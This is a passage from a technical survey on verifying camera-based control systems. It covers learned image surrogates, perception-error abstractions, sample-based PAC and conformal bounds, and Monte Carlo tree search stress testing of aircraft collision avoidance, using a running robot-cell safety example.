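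Latents cause much of the looseness. A proof has to cover their whole range, but they have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range is realistic. Katz and colleagues cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator produced strange images near the ends. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes latents, so its surrogate produces exactly one image per state. On four control problems, this made the bounds on how well the system met its requirement between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than with an adversarial generator. Part of the improvement comes from proving less, because with one image per state the proof covers no variation in light or weather.

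### A world model with the sun as an input

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latents but gives them physical meaning. Its main test is the emergency-braking problem, in which a car with a camera must stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle. In the colour version, the only latent is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof over the full range covers a stated set of conditions.

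The images used to train and test the surrogate come from CARLA, a driving simulator. They cover 240 approaches to the obstacle, each with a different sun altitude, for a total of 13,056 frames. Fifty of the approaches were kept aside for testing. Training adjusts the surrogate until its image for a given state and sun altitude matches the recorded frame, pixel by pixel and in overall structure. This took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. The surrogate has 28,591 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the adversarial generator that Cai and colleagues released for the same problem. The state determines the picture's layout, and the latent rescales and shifts whole layers of the picture to change the lighting.

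Standard verifiers can bound every operation in this network except the rescaling, which multiplies a quantity *a* that depends on the sun by a quantity *b* that depends on the state. If *a* is at least *l* and *b* is at least *m*, then (*a* − *l*)(*b* − *m*) ≥ 0, which gives the linear lower bound *ab* ≥ *lb* + *ma* − *lm*. Three similar inequalities give the remaining linear bounds on *ab*.

The starting states range from 0 to 60 m and from 0 to 30 m/s. Akinwande and colleagues divide them into 100 × 100 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s, and treat each cell in turn:

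1. Simulate 5,000 random starting states and latents. If one run ends in a collision, mark the whole cell as falsified.
2. Otherwise, bound the images for the whole cell and all latents, then the distance the network reads from them, the brake command and the next states. Repeat until the car has certainly stopped or might have hit the obstacle.
3. If the result is inconclusive, tighten the bounds and split the cell into as many as 6 × 6 parts.
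4. For parts that remain, bound several steps at once, so that less error accumulates.
5. Finally, work backwards from the collision to find the states that could still lead to it, and try to show that the car is never in one of them.

| Surrogate | Method | Verified | Falsified | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial generator, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
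| Adversarial generator, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Resolving every cell of the greyscale problem is a clear advance in verification, but that result uses the older generator, whose four latents have no physical meaning. The world model's result is incomplete, mostly because 1,822 of its unresolved cells have not yet been analysed. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that the whole colour problem would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also used a simpler network to estimate distance in place of the original attention-based one. In 10 GPU-hours they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only 10 with an attention network of the original size, although the attention network's distance errors were less than half as large. For the aircraft, they compared only image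 quality.

The totals also include many cells in which the camera makes no difference. In the model, the car slows by 2.53 m/s² without braking and by 7.93 m/s² with full braking. From 15 m/s it therefore stops within about 45 m whatever the network does, and never in less than about 15 m. Across the whole grid, about 3,770 cells are safe with any network, and about 3,310 contain states from which no network could prevent a collision. The images matter in the remaining 2,900 or so. If, as seems likely, the unresolved cells of the colour problem are all among these, the analysis has resolved a little over a third of the cells that depend on the camera, compared with over 80% of the whole grid.

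The world model handles a much more realistic scene than the geometric method, varies the light, and supports proofs over as many as 238 steps rather than a handful, though its images are smaller, at 32 by 32 pixels. More importantly, an analyst can inspect a geometric model and argue that it matches what the camera records, for example that rotating a joint rotates the arm in the image, but cannot do the same for the world model's 28,591 fitted parameters. Estornell and colleagues object to learned surrogates for this reason, since the resulting sets may not contain everything the real system can do.

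### Leaving the image out

Treating the camera and network as one component, as suggested for the robot cell, removes the image from the model. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) does this for vehicles that steer by camera. Its abstraction maps each true state to a set of possible estimates.

One of their examples is a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings. They divide the car's positions and headings into cells. In each cell, they fit a linear function to recorded estimates, which captures the network's typical bias. They then compute how far an estimate can be from this line before the controller would steer the car further off course, and allow any estimate closer than that. Using a software verifier, they confirmed that the controller's code is safe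 with any allowed estimate.

The allowed sets are constructed so that the proof succeeds, but the real network's estimates may fall outside them. Hsieh and colleagues tested how often this happens on at least 300 images per cell, with two-, four- and six-lane roads in daylight and at dawn. With the finest division, over 90% of the estimates fell within the allowed set in several cells, but hardly any did in others. The worst cells included those where the car was already centred and straight. The proof requires that the error never grow, so when the error is almost zero, only a near-perfect estimate is allowed, though a failure there does little harm. The estimates fitted the allowed sets better when the test included only two-lane roads.

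Like the weakest-assumption method, this one works however large the network is. Engineers can also easily see from its abstraction where the network's errors exceed what the controller tolerates. But Hsieh warns against treating the 90% as a probability that the car is safe. The figure depends on how often each state and condition occurs in the test, and those frequencies may be different on the road.

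### Does the surrogate match the camera?

A proof about a surrogate also holds for the real camera if, in every state and under all conditions, the command that results from the real image is among those the verifier allowed for the surrogate's images. The real and surrogate images need not be alike. Nobody can prove that this condition holds without a description of the real images, so researchers measure agreement on samples.

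Katz and colleagues computed the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can draw. This showed that one version of the generator left out large parts of the centre line's dashes. They also compared the controller's readings on real and generated images, and its path from nine starting points. Akinwande and colleagues tested their world model on frames from approaches it had not seen in training. Its typical error per pixel was 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.191 for the adversarial generator. The comparison favours the world model somewhat, because it received each frame's sun altitude while the generator's latents stayed at their central values. An error of 0.118 is about 30 brightness levels out of 255. Robustness proofs usually allow only one or two levels, so they can't cover the difference between the surrogate's images and the camera's.

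Pixel error also poorly predicts whether the controller will behave the same way. Geng and colleagues trained a surrogate for a car that has to climb a hill, first to match the images and then to match the controller's commands as well. The second version's images were slightly worse, but the average command error fell from 0.248 to 0.018, and the gap between simulated and real paths shrank from 3.05% to 0.07% of the range of states. Checking commands and paths is therefore more informative, though it makes the surrogate specific to one controller. The factory would have to repeat the check if it retrained its person detector.

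All these figures are averages or shares over samples, but the proof requires agreement in every case. Even with an average command error of 0.018, the real controller could do the opposite of what the surrogate predicts on a rare image. All of these studies also used a simulator as the "real" camera. Hsieh and colleagues note that engineers could collect the same data with an actual vehicle, at a higher cost.

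### Rain, glare and new objects

A change in the surroundings can invalidate the surrogate without affecting its score. If the training images contain no rain, the surrogate generates images without rain. The test images usually come from the same recordings, so they contain no rain either, and the measured agreement does not drop. Katz and colleagues took their images from 200 m of one runway and left other weather and times of day to future work. The colour world model covers the sun's altitude but not rain or fog. TaxiNet's much poorer results on dark images show that such conditions can matter a great deal.

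Hsieh repeated the error measurements at several fog levels in a simulation where drones fly in formation and work out their relative positions by matching features in photographs of the ground. He took the largest position error at each distance as the bound for the proof. Thicker fog raised the bound. In the densest fog, the software found only one matching feature for one pair of photographs, and it needs eight. Once the bound exceeds the intended spacing, the proof no longer rules out a collision. The method exposes the risk here, but only because Hsieh knew about the fog and took new samples in it.

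In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), the analyst first proves safety with an abstraction built from samples, then separately validates the guarantee for the setting in which the system will operate.

Glare is harder to model than overall brightness. The world model's latent adjusts whole layers of the picture, which suits a brighter or darker day but not a bright spot that moves across the lens. The sun's altitude also doesn't specify its compass direction, which determines whether it shines into the camera. An engineer could add latents for direction, rain and dirt on the lens, but each one needs training images and widens the set the verifier has to cover.

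A new object is a different kind of omission, because the model has no variable for it. If someone leaves a ladder in the robot cell, the geometric model has no mask for it and the generative model does not produce images containing one. The ladder might hide the worker's legs from the camera in positions where the proof relies on the network detecting the worker. The analyst can add the ladder's position to the state and collect new images, but only after someone has identified a ladder as a possible obstruction.

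## Estimating an abstraction from samples

Surrogate cameras, measured error bounds and learned automata all come from a limited number of recorded cases, but a safety proof requires them to hold in unrecorded cases too. The analyst can justify extending them to those cases either by checking the abstraction against known equations at every point or by estimating from the samples how often it will be wrong.

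### Checking the error against known equations

Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, start from equations of motion that are known but hard to analyse. They replace them with a small ReLU network, which is linear in pieces and therefore easier to handle. Two programs take turns:

1. A learner fits the network N to the true rate of change f at a set of sampled states.
2. A certifier searches the whole region of interest for a state x where N(x) differs from f(x) by more than a chosen ε. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and tries again.

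The certifier is a solver that reasons about formulas, so it covers every point in the region, not only the sampled ones. If it proves that the error is at most ε throughout the region, then the true rate of change is always within ε of N(x). The abstraction allows every rate in that range, so every motion of the real system within the region is also a motion of the abstraction, which makes the abstraction sound.

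The method proved safety for all six test models, taking between 19 seconds and about five minutes for each. Flow*, an established tool, proved safety for only two, but was much faster on those. The models were small, and Abate and colleagues report that the solver performs poorly with many variables. The method also can't handle the robot cell's camera and person detector, because the certifier needs a formula for f.

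### Why samples alone are not enough

Suppose the factory measures the detector's delay between a worker crossing the 2.0 m line and the stop command. It tests a thousand walking speeds, and the delay is never more than 0.4 s. These results are also consistent with a detector that takes 5 s at some speed between two tested ones. Testing more speeds makes the gaps smaller but never closes them, so, as with the combination lock, the analyst needs a further premise to bound the delay at untested speeds.

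One possible premise is a limit on how much the delay can change with walking speed, called a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the delay changes by at most 0.2 s for each 1 m/s, and the factory runs 16 tests, one every 0.1 m/s from 0.1 to 1.6 m/s. Every speed in that range is within 0.05 m/s of a tested one, so no delay in the range exceeds the largest measured delay by more than 0.01 s. But if five factors matter, such as speed, direction and lighting, a grid with 16 values for each needs over a million tests.

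The factory also cannot know the constant, and there may not be one, because the delay jumps if the network's answer flips from "person" to "cart" at a certain angle. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in methods that need a limit on random disturbances. Engineers choose the limit from data or by judgement, and the guarantee holds only if the limit covers every disturbance that occurs.

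The alternative is to assume that the tests and future cases are drawn independently from the same fixed probability distribution, which the analyst doesn't need to know. This assumption doesn't rule out a 5 s delay, but it lets the analyst bound how often one is likely to occur.

### What 299 approaches can show

If the delay exceeds a fixed limit in a fraction ε of all approaches, a random approach stays within the limit with probability 1 − ε, and N independent approaches all do so with probability (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 1% and N = 299, this is 0.99^299, or just under 5%.

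The factory can even use the largest recorded delay as its limit, although it learns that value only from the tests. Let q be the delay that exactly 1% of approaches exceed. The largest recorded delay is too low only if all 299 recorded delays are below q, which again has probability 0.99^299. The factory can therefore have 95% confidence that at most 1% of future approaches will take longer than the slowest of the 299. Huang and colleagues give the general rule that N must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − ε), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong.

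If the slowest response took 0.4 s, the analyst can put a 0.4 s deadline into the model of the cell, well within the 0.75 s safety limit. The proof about the rest of the cell then applies to every approach that meets the deadline.

Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, contrast such results with model-based analysis, which covers every run. The 95% describes how reliable the tests are. If many factories did the same, up to one in 20 would draw an unrepresentative set and choose too short a deadline. The 1% limits the share of future approaches in which the response is slower than the deadline. At that limit, a worker who enters the zone 200 times a day could meet two slow responses a day. Reducing the chance of an unrepresentative set to one in a billion takes only 2,062 test approaches instead of 299. Lowering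 the 1% takes many more, and the factory would need about three million tests to show with 95% confidence that at most one approach in a million is slower than the deadline.

The 1% limit applies to the average over all the workers, clothes, postures and lighting in the distribution, so it doesn't give a probability for any single approach. If workers bend over a trolley in 1% of approaches, the detector could miss them every time and still meet the limit. The result also doesn't limit how late a response can be. It could take 0.41 s or never come. 299 approaches by one person on one afternoon are not independent samples of a year's work.

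An abstraction with more than one fitted number needs more samples. If the analyst fits a straight line as low as possible above all the samples, choosing both its slope and its height, the condition from Dietrich and colleagues becomes (1 − ε)^N + Nε(1 − ε)^(N−1) ≤ δ. For the same ε of 1% and confidence of 95% (δ = 0.05), this requires 473 samples, compared with 299 for one fitted number.

The holdout method avoids this by fitting the abstraction on one set of runs and testing it on fresh ones. Because the abstraction is fixed before the test, the original formula applies however many numbers the analyst fitted. The method also gives a bound when some test runs fail. One slow response among 299 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. Dietrich and colleagues recommend the method when the analyst wants a tight bound with few assumptions.

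### Learning how fast runs drift apart

Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, use a fitted line to analyse cars whose motion is available only as a simulator. The rules for switching between modes such as cruising, braking and changing lane are known. For each mode, their tool DryVR learns how far apart two runs can move. If two runs start a distance d apart, it assumes that after t seconds they are at most

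d · K · e^(γt)

apart, for some constants K and γ. Dividing by d and taking logarithms turns this into a straight line: the logarithm of the growth in distance is at most γt + ln K. DryVR simulates runs from random starting states, calculates the growth for pairs of runs at many times, and finds a low line that lies above all these points.

One simulated run can then bound many others. Suppose K = 1.2 and γ = 0.1 per second. After five seconds, a run that started within 0.5 m of the simulated one is at most 0.5 × 1.2 × e^0.5, or about 1 m, away from it. DryVR surrounds the simulated run with a tube based on this bound and checks whether the tube touches an unsafe state. If the result is unclear, it splits the starting states into smaller sets, which gives narrower tubes.

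The tool took less than four minutes on a laptop for each of eight listed problems, including overtaking and merging. It reported five as safe and three as unsafe. Fan and colleagues prove that these answers are right if the learned bounds are right, so the guarantee depends on the fitted line.

DryVR gives (1/ε) ln(1/δ) as a sufficient number of samples, which is 300 for a 1% error rate and 95% confidence. But its short proof assumes the line was chosen before sampling, and for a line fitted to the samples the figure should be 473. DryVR also takes many points from only 10 to 20 runs, and points from the same run are not independent. Its test on 1,000 new runs per mode is better evidence. With more than 20 training runs, the bound held for over 99.9% of the points. However, a run can contain up to 10,000 points, and a single point where the bound fails could cause the analysis to miss a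 collision.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to turn samples into an error bound without assumptions about how a network works. The analyst runs the network on *n* calibration cases that were not used to train it and gives each a score, such as the error in the estimated distance. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. With 19 calibration cases, the new score has a 1/20 chance of being the largest, so there is a 95% chance that it doesn't exceed the largest calibration score.

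Nineteen cases are enough here, whereas the earlier formula requires 59 for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, because the guarantee here is weaker. The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn. Huang and colleagues calculate that with 100 calibration cases, the set drawn gives less than 95% coverage 43.6% of the time. A safety analyst usually calculates the bound once and relies on it, so the average gives little assurance about that particular bound. Using a higher-ranked score as the bound restores the separate confidence level, but raises the minimum back to 59 cases.

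A bound for one image is also not enough for a whole run. A worker walking at 0.8 m/s takes 2.5 s to cross the 2.0 m zone, and the camera captures 50 images in that time. If each image's bound failed independently with probability 5%, at least one would fail in 92% of approaches.

The usual correction uses the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the total at 5% over 50 steps, each step may fail with probability 0.1%, so it needs 99.9% coverage. The chance that a new score is larger than all *n* calibration scores must then be at most 1 in 1,000, which requires at least 999 calibration samples for each step. With exactly 999, the error bound is the largest error in the sample, so a single outlier can determine it. The reachable-set calculation must then allow for that error at that step, and the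 excess accumulates.

Much of this width is unnecessary. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities as if no two failures occurred in the same run, but a network that misjudges a worker in one image is likely to misjudge the same worker in the next ones. Huang and colleagues therefore score each run by its largest error, with the error at each step measured relative to the typical error at that step. One bound then covers the whole run, and 59 runs are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, however many steps a run has.

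### Bounds that depend on the state

Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) reduce the waste further in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They observe that perception errors often depend more on where the system is than on how much time has passed. A lidar, which measures distances with a laser, may work well in a straight corridor and badly near a corner, so a single bound large enough for the corner would be looser than necessary in the corridor.

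The method divides the states into regions. For each run, it records the largest error in each region, and conformal prediction turns these errors into one bound per region. The union bound then adds up the probabilities of failure over regions instead of steps. For 95% coverage with seven equally weighted regions, the method needs at least 139 runs through each region, compared with 1,799 runs for 90 separate steps.

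A search program chooses the regions using a separate set of runs. It prioritises narrow bounds where the system spends the most time and in the early steps, because early errors have the most time to grow. It can also divide the permitted 5% unequally between regions. The analyst then computes reachable sets as usual from the known equations of motion and controller, allowing any perception error up to the bound for the current region.

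Geng and colleagues compared this with an existing method whose bounds vary with time, using two tests. In Mountain Car, a standard control problem, a weak car must swing back and forth to climb a hill, and a network estimates its position from a picture. In the other test, a model racing car takes a corner using lidar. The table gives the smallest reachable sets each method achieved.

| | Mountain Car | Racing car |
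|---|---|---|
| Steps | 90 | 50 |
| Runs for regions / bounds / testing | 500 / 1,500 / 2,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 2,000 |
| Total size of reachable sets, by state | 4.36 | 2.456 m² |
| Total size of reachable sets, by time | 5.51 | 2.469 m² |
| Test runs within the bounds, by state | 95.2% | 97.5% |
| Test runs within the bounds, by time | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| Computing time, by state | 256 hours | 213 hours |
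| Computing time, by time | 48 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the reachable sets are about 21% smaller. Computing them takes five times as long because a set that crosses a border between regions splits into branches. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than with the time-based method. For the racing car, the difference in size is negligible. The distance from the walls is a more useful gain, since in the analysis the car stays about 21 cm away, compared with 20 cm.

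The racing car's controller also creates many branches because it always steers fully left or fully right. Geng and colleagues merge similar branches to limit their number. Allowing 100 branches per step instead of 300 halved the computing time without reducing the proven distance from the wall. With only 25, the proven distance fell to 9 cm.

These sets are narrow partly because they don't have to contain every run. The guarantee allows one run in 20 to leave them, which would be far too many for a machine that could injure someone. To reduce this to one in a million, conformal prediction would need at least 999,999 calibration runs, even with a single region.

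### When conditions change after the sampling

The main objection to all these estimates is that future conditions may differ from the sampled ones. If the factory replaces its lamps, or the workers put on winter coats, new approaches come from a different distribution than the 299 sampled ones, and the 95% confidence no longer applies. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to imitate poor conditions that the network had not been trained for, but the calibration and test images had the same blur, so they did not test this kind of change. Their results show that the method can bound a network's errors in bad conditions if the calibration runs include those conditions.

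A safety measure can itself change the distribution. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for a simulated robot that stands in for a taxiing aircraft. Conformal prediction turns each camera image into a set of positions that should contain the true one, and the guard permits an action only if it is safe at every position in the set. Raising the required coverage from 95% to 99.5% made failures rarer but also left the robot stuck with no permitted action more often.

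The calibration data, however, were collected without the guard. The guard changes the robot's actions, and so the positions it visits and the images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues therefore don't claim the local safety guarantee they were aiming for. They suggest collecting new data with the guard on, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this process would establish the guarantee.

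Huang and colleagues make their bounds less sensitive to such changes. They fit a model that predicts each run from its starting state and the commands, and calibrate only the difference between prediction and outcome. When a new controller steers the system elsewhere, the prediction changes too, and the calibrated error changes only to the extent that the model is inaccurate. In their experiments, average coverage stayed above 99% when both the starting states and the controller changed, while sets calibrated directly on the states lost coverage. The method assumes that the random disturbances stay the same, so it could help with a new controller but not with fog.

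The factory can also keep checking how many approaches take longer than 0.4 s, because the cell's scanner can record when each worker crosses the line. If the true share is still at most 1%, the probability of five or more slow responses in 100 approaches is at most about 0.3%, so seeing that many would be good reason to stop and recalibrate. But this check is slow to detect moderate changes. If the share rose to 3%, a batch of 100 would contain five or more slow responses only 18% of the time. A single count across all positions can also miss a large change that affects only a few of them.

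*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* describes a method that divides the states into small tiles and records how often the network's estimate is off by each amount in each tile. About a hundred images per tile give only rough frequencies, so the model contains a range for each probability. A model checker then uses the worst combination within these ranges to calculate a lower bound on the probability that the system reaches its goal safely.

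Before using the system in a new setting, the analyst collects new runs there, with the true positions known. For each tile, the analyst starts with a Bayesian prior that treats all possible error frequencies as equally likely, then updates it with the new counts. This gives the probability that the frequencies in the new setting still lie within the model's ranges. If they do in every tile, the old safety result also applies there.

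The paper tests this on a simulated vehicle heading for a target whose position it can only estimate. In four unchanged settings, the scores were between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten settings with a large constant error added to the estimates, the scores were all zero, and the vehicle reached its target in only 2.5% to 50.5% of runs. The check separated these two groups perfectly, but the comparison left out smaller shifts because it was unclear whether they violated the model. A check would be most useful for those smaller shifts, since engineers would probably notice a vehicle that misses its target half the time.

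The safety limits were also loose. For the unchanged settings, the model guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs, but the vehicle succeeded in every run. On Mountain Car, the paper reports a limit of 99.9%, but this is for starting states where the car is already moving fast towards the goal.

The paper reports the median score over all tiles because tiles with little data produce very low scores even when nothing has changed. However, its theorem supports only the lowest score of any tile. The median can stay high while the model is wrong in almost half the tiles. For example, if a new lamp blinded the factory's detector only when the worker was close to the arm, the median might not change.

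## Searching by simulation alone: random sampling and Monte Carlo tree search

An analyst can run the whole system in a simulator and look for failures directly, instead of fitting an abstraction to samples and proving something about it. This works even when source code is missing or a neural network is large, because nobody has to describe what a component does. However, the analyst learns nothing certain about runs that nobody simulated, and the value of the results depends on which of three tasks the analyst is doing.

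Corso and colleagues define three tasks. Falsification is the search for any input that makes the system break its safety requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis is the search for the failing input with the highest probability, given a model of how often each input occurs. Failure-probability estimation estimates how often the system fails when inputs occur as often as they do in use.

In the robot cell, falsification might find a worker who crawls into the zone under a blanket, while a search for the most likely failure might find a worker bending over a trolley. Estimating the failure probability might give one late stop in 100,000 approaches. Engineers can fix a fault after seeing one example, but whoever approves the cell needs the rate. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain why a counterexample alone can be useless. An oncoming car can always swerve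 into another car's lane at the last moment, and no software could prevent that collision. A search that ignores probability will keep finding such cases.

### What the simulator must offer

For any of these tasks, the analyst must be able to reset the simulator to a known state, control its inputs and recognise a failure. A guided search also needs a number that measures how close a safe run came to failing.

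Lee and colleagues needed very little access to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. They received it as a compiled program whose memory they could not see. Their search could reset the simulation, advance it by one step and check whether the run was over. For each step it supplied a seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator. The same seed always produces the same values, so the search could return to any earlier state by resetting the simulator and replaying the seeds. After each step, the simulator returned the probability density of the random values it had drawn, whether a failure had occurred, and the miss distance. The method fails if anything random happens outside the generator, for example if the result depends on which of two parallel programs finishes first.

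A common measure of closeness is robustness, the margin by which a run satisfies a requirement. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates it with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. The robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that time. If the driver holds full throttle at first and then releases it, the car peaks at 119.6, so the robustness is 0.4. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2, so the robustness is −0.2. A negative value means the run breaks the requirement. When a requirement has two parts joined by "and", the robustness is the smaller of the two margins. When they are joined by "or", it is the larger.

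### Random sampling and the 3/N rule

The simplest search draws each run's inputs at random. If the draws are independent and follow real operating conditions, then after N runs without a failure, the analyst can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/N. This approximates the calculation behind the 299 approaches in the factory, where 3/299 is about 1%.

Suppose one simulated approach takes 3.6 s. The factory can run 500 approaches in 30 minutes, and if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure, or 125 days. A thousand computers would finish those runs in three hours, so small failure rates can be measured when simulations are fast.

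The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the system is or how many inputs it has, but it does depend on where the inputs come from. Lee and colleagues quote rates of near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, for one version of ACAS X. The rate was 0.017% in a set of six million simulated encounters, 0.036% in a set of 75 million, and 1.9% in a set of 100,000. The software was the same each time, so a failure rate means little without a description of the encounters.

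Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by drawing dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and correcting for this afterwards. If an input x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the simulation, each failure with that input counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. Suppose workers bend over a trolley in 1% of approaches, and the detector responds too late in one in a thousand of those and never otherwise. The true failure rate is then one in 100,000, so 20,000 ordinary runs would produce 0.2 failures on average, and probably none. If workers bend over in half the runs instead, the average rises to ten failures. Each counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 failures, which gives 0.2 failures in 20,000 runs and matches the true rate.

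The correction works only if the simulation includes every situation in which the system can fail, and it becomes erratic if the analyst misjudges which situations are dangerous. In the example, an upright approach has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. One unexpected failure among the upright runs would add about one in 10,000 to the estimate, ten times the rate from all the bent approaches together.

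### How Monte Carlo tree search works

Random sampling ignores what earlier runs revealed. Monte Carlo tree search uses their scores to decide which inputs to try next. The root of its tree is the start of a run, each branch is an input for one time step, and each node s stands for the sequence of inputs that leads to it. The program keeps three numbers: N(s), the number of runs through the node; N(s, a), the number of those that continued with input a; and Q(s, a), their average score. Each run has four stages:

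1. **Selection.** From the root, follow the input with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s, a)). Repeat this until the run reaches a node with an untried input. The first term favours inputs that have scored well, the second favours inputs with few runs, and the constant c sets the balance.
2. **Expansion.** Take an untried input and add a node for it.
3. **Rollout.** Choose the remaining inputs at random and simulate the run to its end.
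4. **Update.** Increase the counts along the path, and move each average towards the new score q: Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) + (q − Q(s, a)) / N(s, a).

In the robot cell with its 2.0 m zone, a worker walks straight in at 1.6 m/s. For each of the first three quarter-seconds, the search chooses whether the worker is upright or bent over. The simulated network detects an upright worker within 0.05 s and misses a bent one. The arm needs 0.5 s to stop. A worker who is upright from the start is still 1.12 m from the arm's reach when the arm stops. Each quarter-second spent bent over at the beginning reduces that distance by 0.4 m, so a worker who stays bent for all three reaches the moving arm. The score is minus the distance left, and c is 0.5.

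| Run | Value of "upright" at the root | Value of "bent" at the root | Simulated postures | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Untried | Untried | Upright, bent, upright | 1.12 m |
| 2 | Tried once | Untried | Bent, upright, bent | 0.72 m |
| 3 | −0.70 | −0.30 | Bent, upright, upright | 0.72 m |
| 4 | −0.60 | −0.35 | Bent, bent, upright | 0.32 m |
| 5 | −0.53 | −0.25 | Bent, bent, bent | Contact |

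Before run 4, for example, the two runs that began with "bent" average −0.72. The second term of the formula adds 0.5 × √(ln 3 / 2) = 0.37, which gives −0.35. In run 5, the search reaches the node "bent, bent", where it has not yet tried either input, and happens to try "bent". If it had tried "upright", it would have found the collision in run 6.

Random sampling would need eight runs on average, because one of the eight sequences fails. Tree search helps little in such a small case. With 20 steps and a single failing sequence, random sampling would need about a million runs, while a tree search that gets a better score for each correct step can approach the failing sequence gradually.

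This version of the method needs a short list of inputs. If the input is a walking speed or a random seed, there is always another untried value, so every run would try a new first step and the tree would never grow deeper. Progressive widening prevents this by allowing a new input at a node only while the number already tried is below k·N(s)^α, where N(s) is the number of visits to the node. Lee and colleagues used k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, so a node with 100 visits has about 25 branches and one with 2,000 visits has about 320. The other runs extend inputs that the search has already tried.

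### When the score misleads the search

The search can miss a failure in one branch because it concentrates on another that looks more promising. In the original design of the cell, the arm could restart while a worker crouched beside it. A longer version of the search above could find this failure by having the worker walk in upright and crouch later. But its first run with the worker upright had the worst score, so it keeps choosing "bent".

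How long this lasts depends heavily on c. If the average for "bent" settles at −0.2, the search returns to "upright" after about 80 runs with c = 0.5, but only after more than 10³⁶ runs with c = 0.1. Lee and colleagues note that tree search with progressive widening converges to the best answer as the number of runs grows without limit, but this guarantee doesn't help when computing time is limited.

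The score also can't guide the search if it stays the same until the failure happens. If every safe run scores −1, all the averages are equal, and the formula depends only on the visit counts. The search then spreads its runs evenly over the inputs and is no better informed than random sampling. A combination lock poses this problem because a nearly correct code gets the same response as any other wrong code. A network that switches abruptly from "person" to "cart" may pose it too, unless the simulator also reports the network's confidence.

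### Stress-testing aircraft collision avoidance

Lee and colleagues applied tree search to ACAS X while it was still in development. They were looking for the most likely failure, so their score combined how probable a run was with how it ended. Each step added the logarithm of its probability density, so unusual manoeuvres scored lower. At the end of the run, they added a bonus if there had been a near mid-air collision and subtracted the miss distance if there had not.

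The 100 starting positions for two aircraft came from a statistical model based on US radar data. For each, the search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 one-second steps, varying how the pilots flew when they had no instruction from ACAS X. Simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three seconds. The search found near collisions from 18 of the 100 starting positions. With three aircraft and 1,000 simulations per starting position, it found near collisions from 25 of 100.

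Many of the failures came from bad timing rather than a single fault. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the first pilot was told to climb but before that pilot responded, and the pilot then began climbing from below the other aircraft. A failure with three aircraft was more useful to the developers. ACAS X systems coordinate in pairs, and under rare conditions all three received conflicting messages and flew at the same climb rate without separating. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

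The 18% is the share of starting positions from which a search that was trying to cause a near collision did so at least once, not a failure rate. The failure rate for a later version of ACAS X, on encounters from the same statistical model, was 0.017%, about a thousand times lower. Counting the failing runs within a search wouldn't give a failure rate either, because a search that finds a failure spends more runs near it. The 3/N rule doesn't apply to a tree search that finds no failure, because its runs aren't independent draws from real conditions. Lee and colleagues say that when their search found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was reachable or the search had missed one.

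They also compared the tree search with random sampling on a laptop, giving both the same computing time. With up to about 2,500 seconds per starting position, the tree search found more near collisions as the time increased, and random sampling found none. This is strong evidence for the tree search when the starting position is fixed, but weaker evidence that it is the best way to find any near collision, because a random sampler could also draw a new starting position for every run. At a rate of 0.017%, the 200,000 simulations of the two-aircraft experiment would then contain about 35 near collisions. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from a different version and a different simulation.

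A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. Out of 2,700 starting positions, it found ten that led to near collisions with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system. A search for the opposite case found 22 that led to near collisions only with TCAS. Random-sampling studies also show that ACAS X is safer, and they are better evidence of this, but the paired search supplied individual cases to study. In some of them, ACAS X failed because it warns later, which is also how it avoids unnecessary warnings.

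### Car controllers and the random baseline

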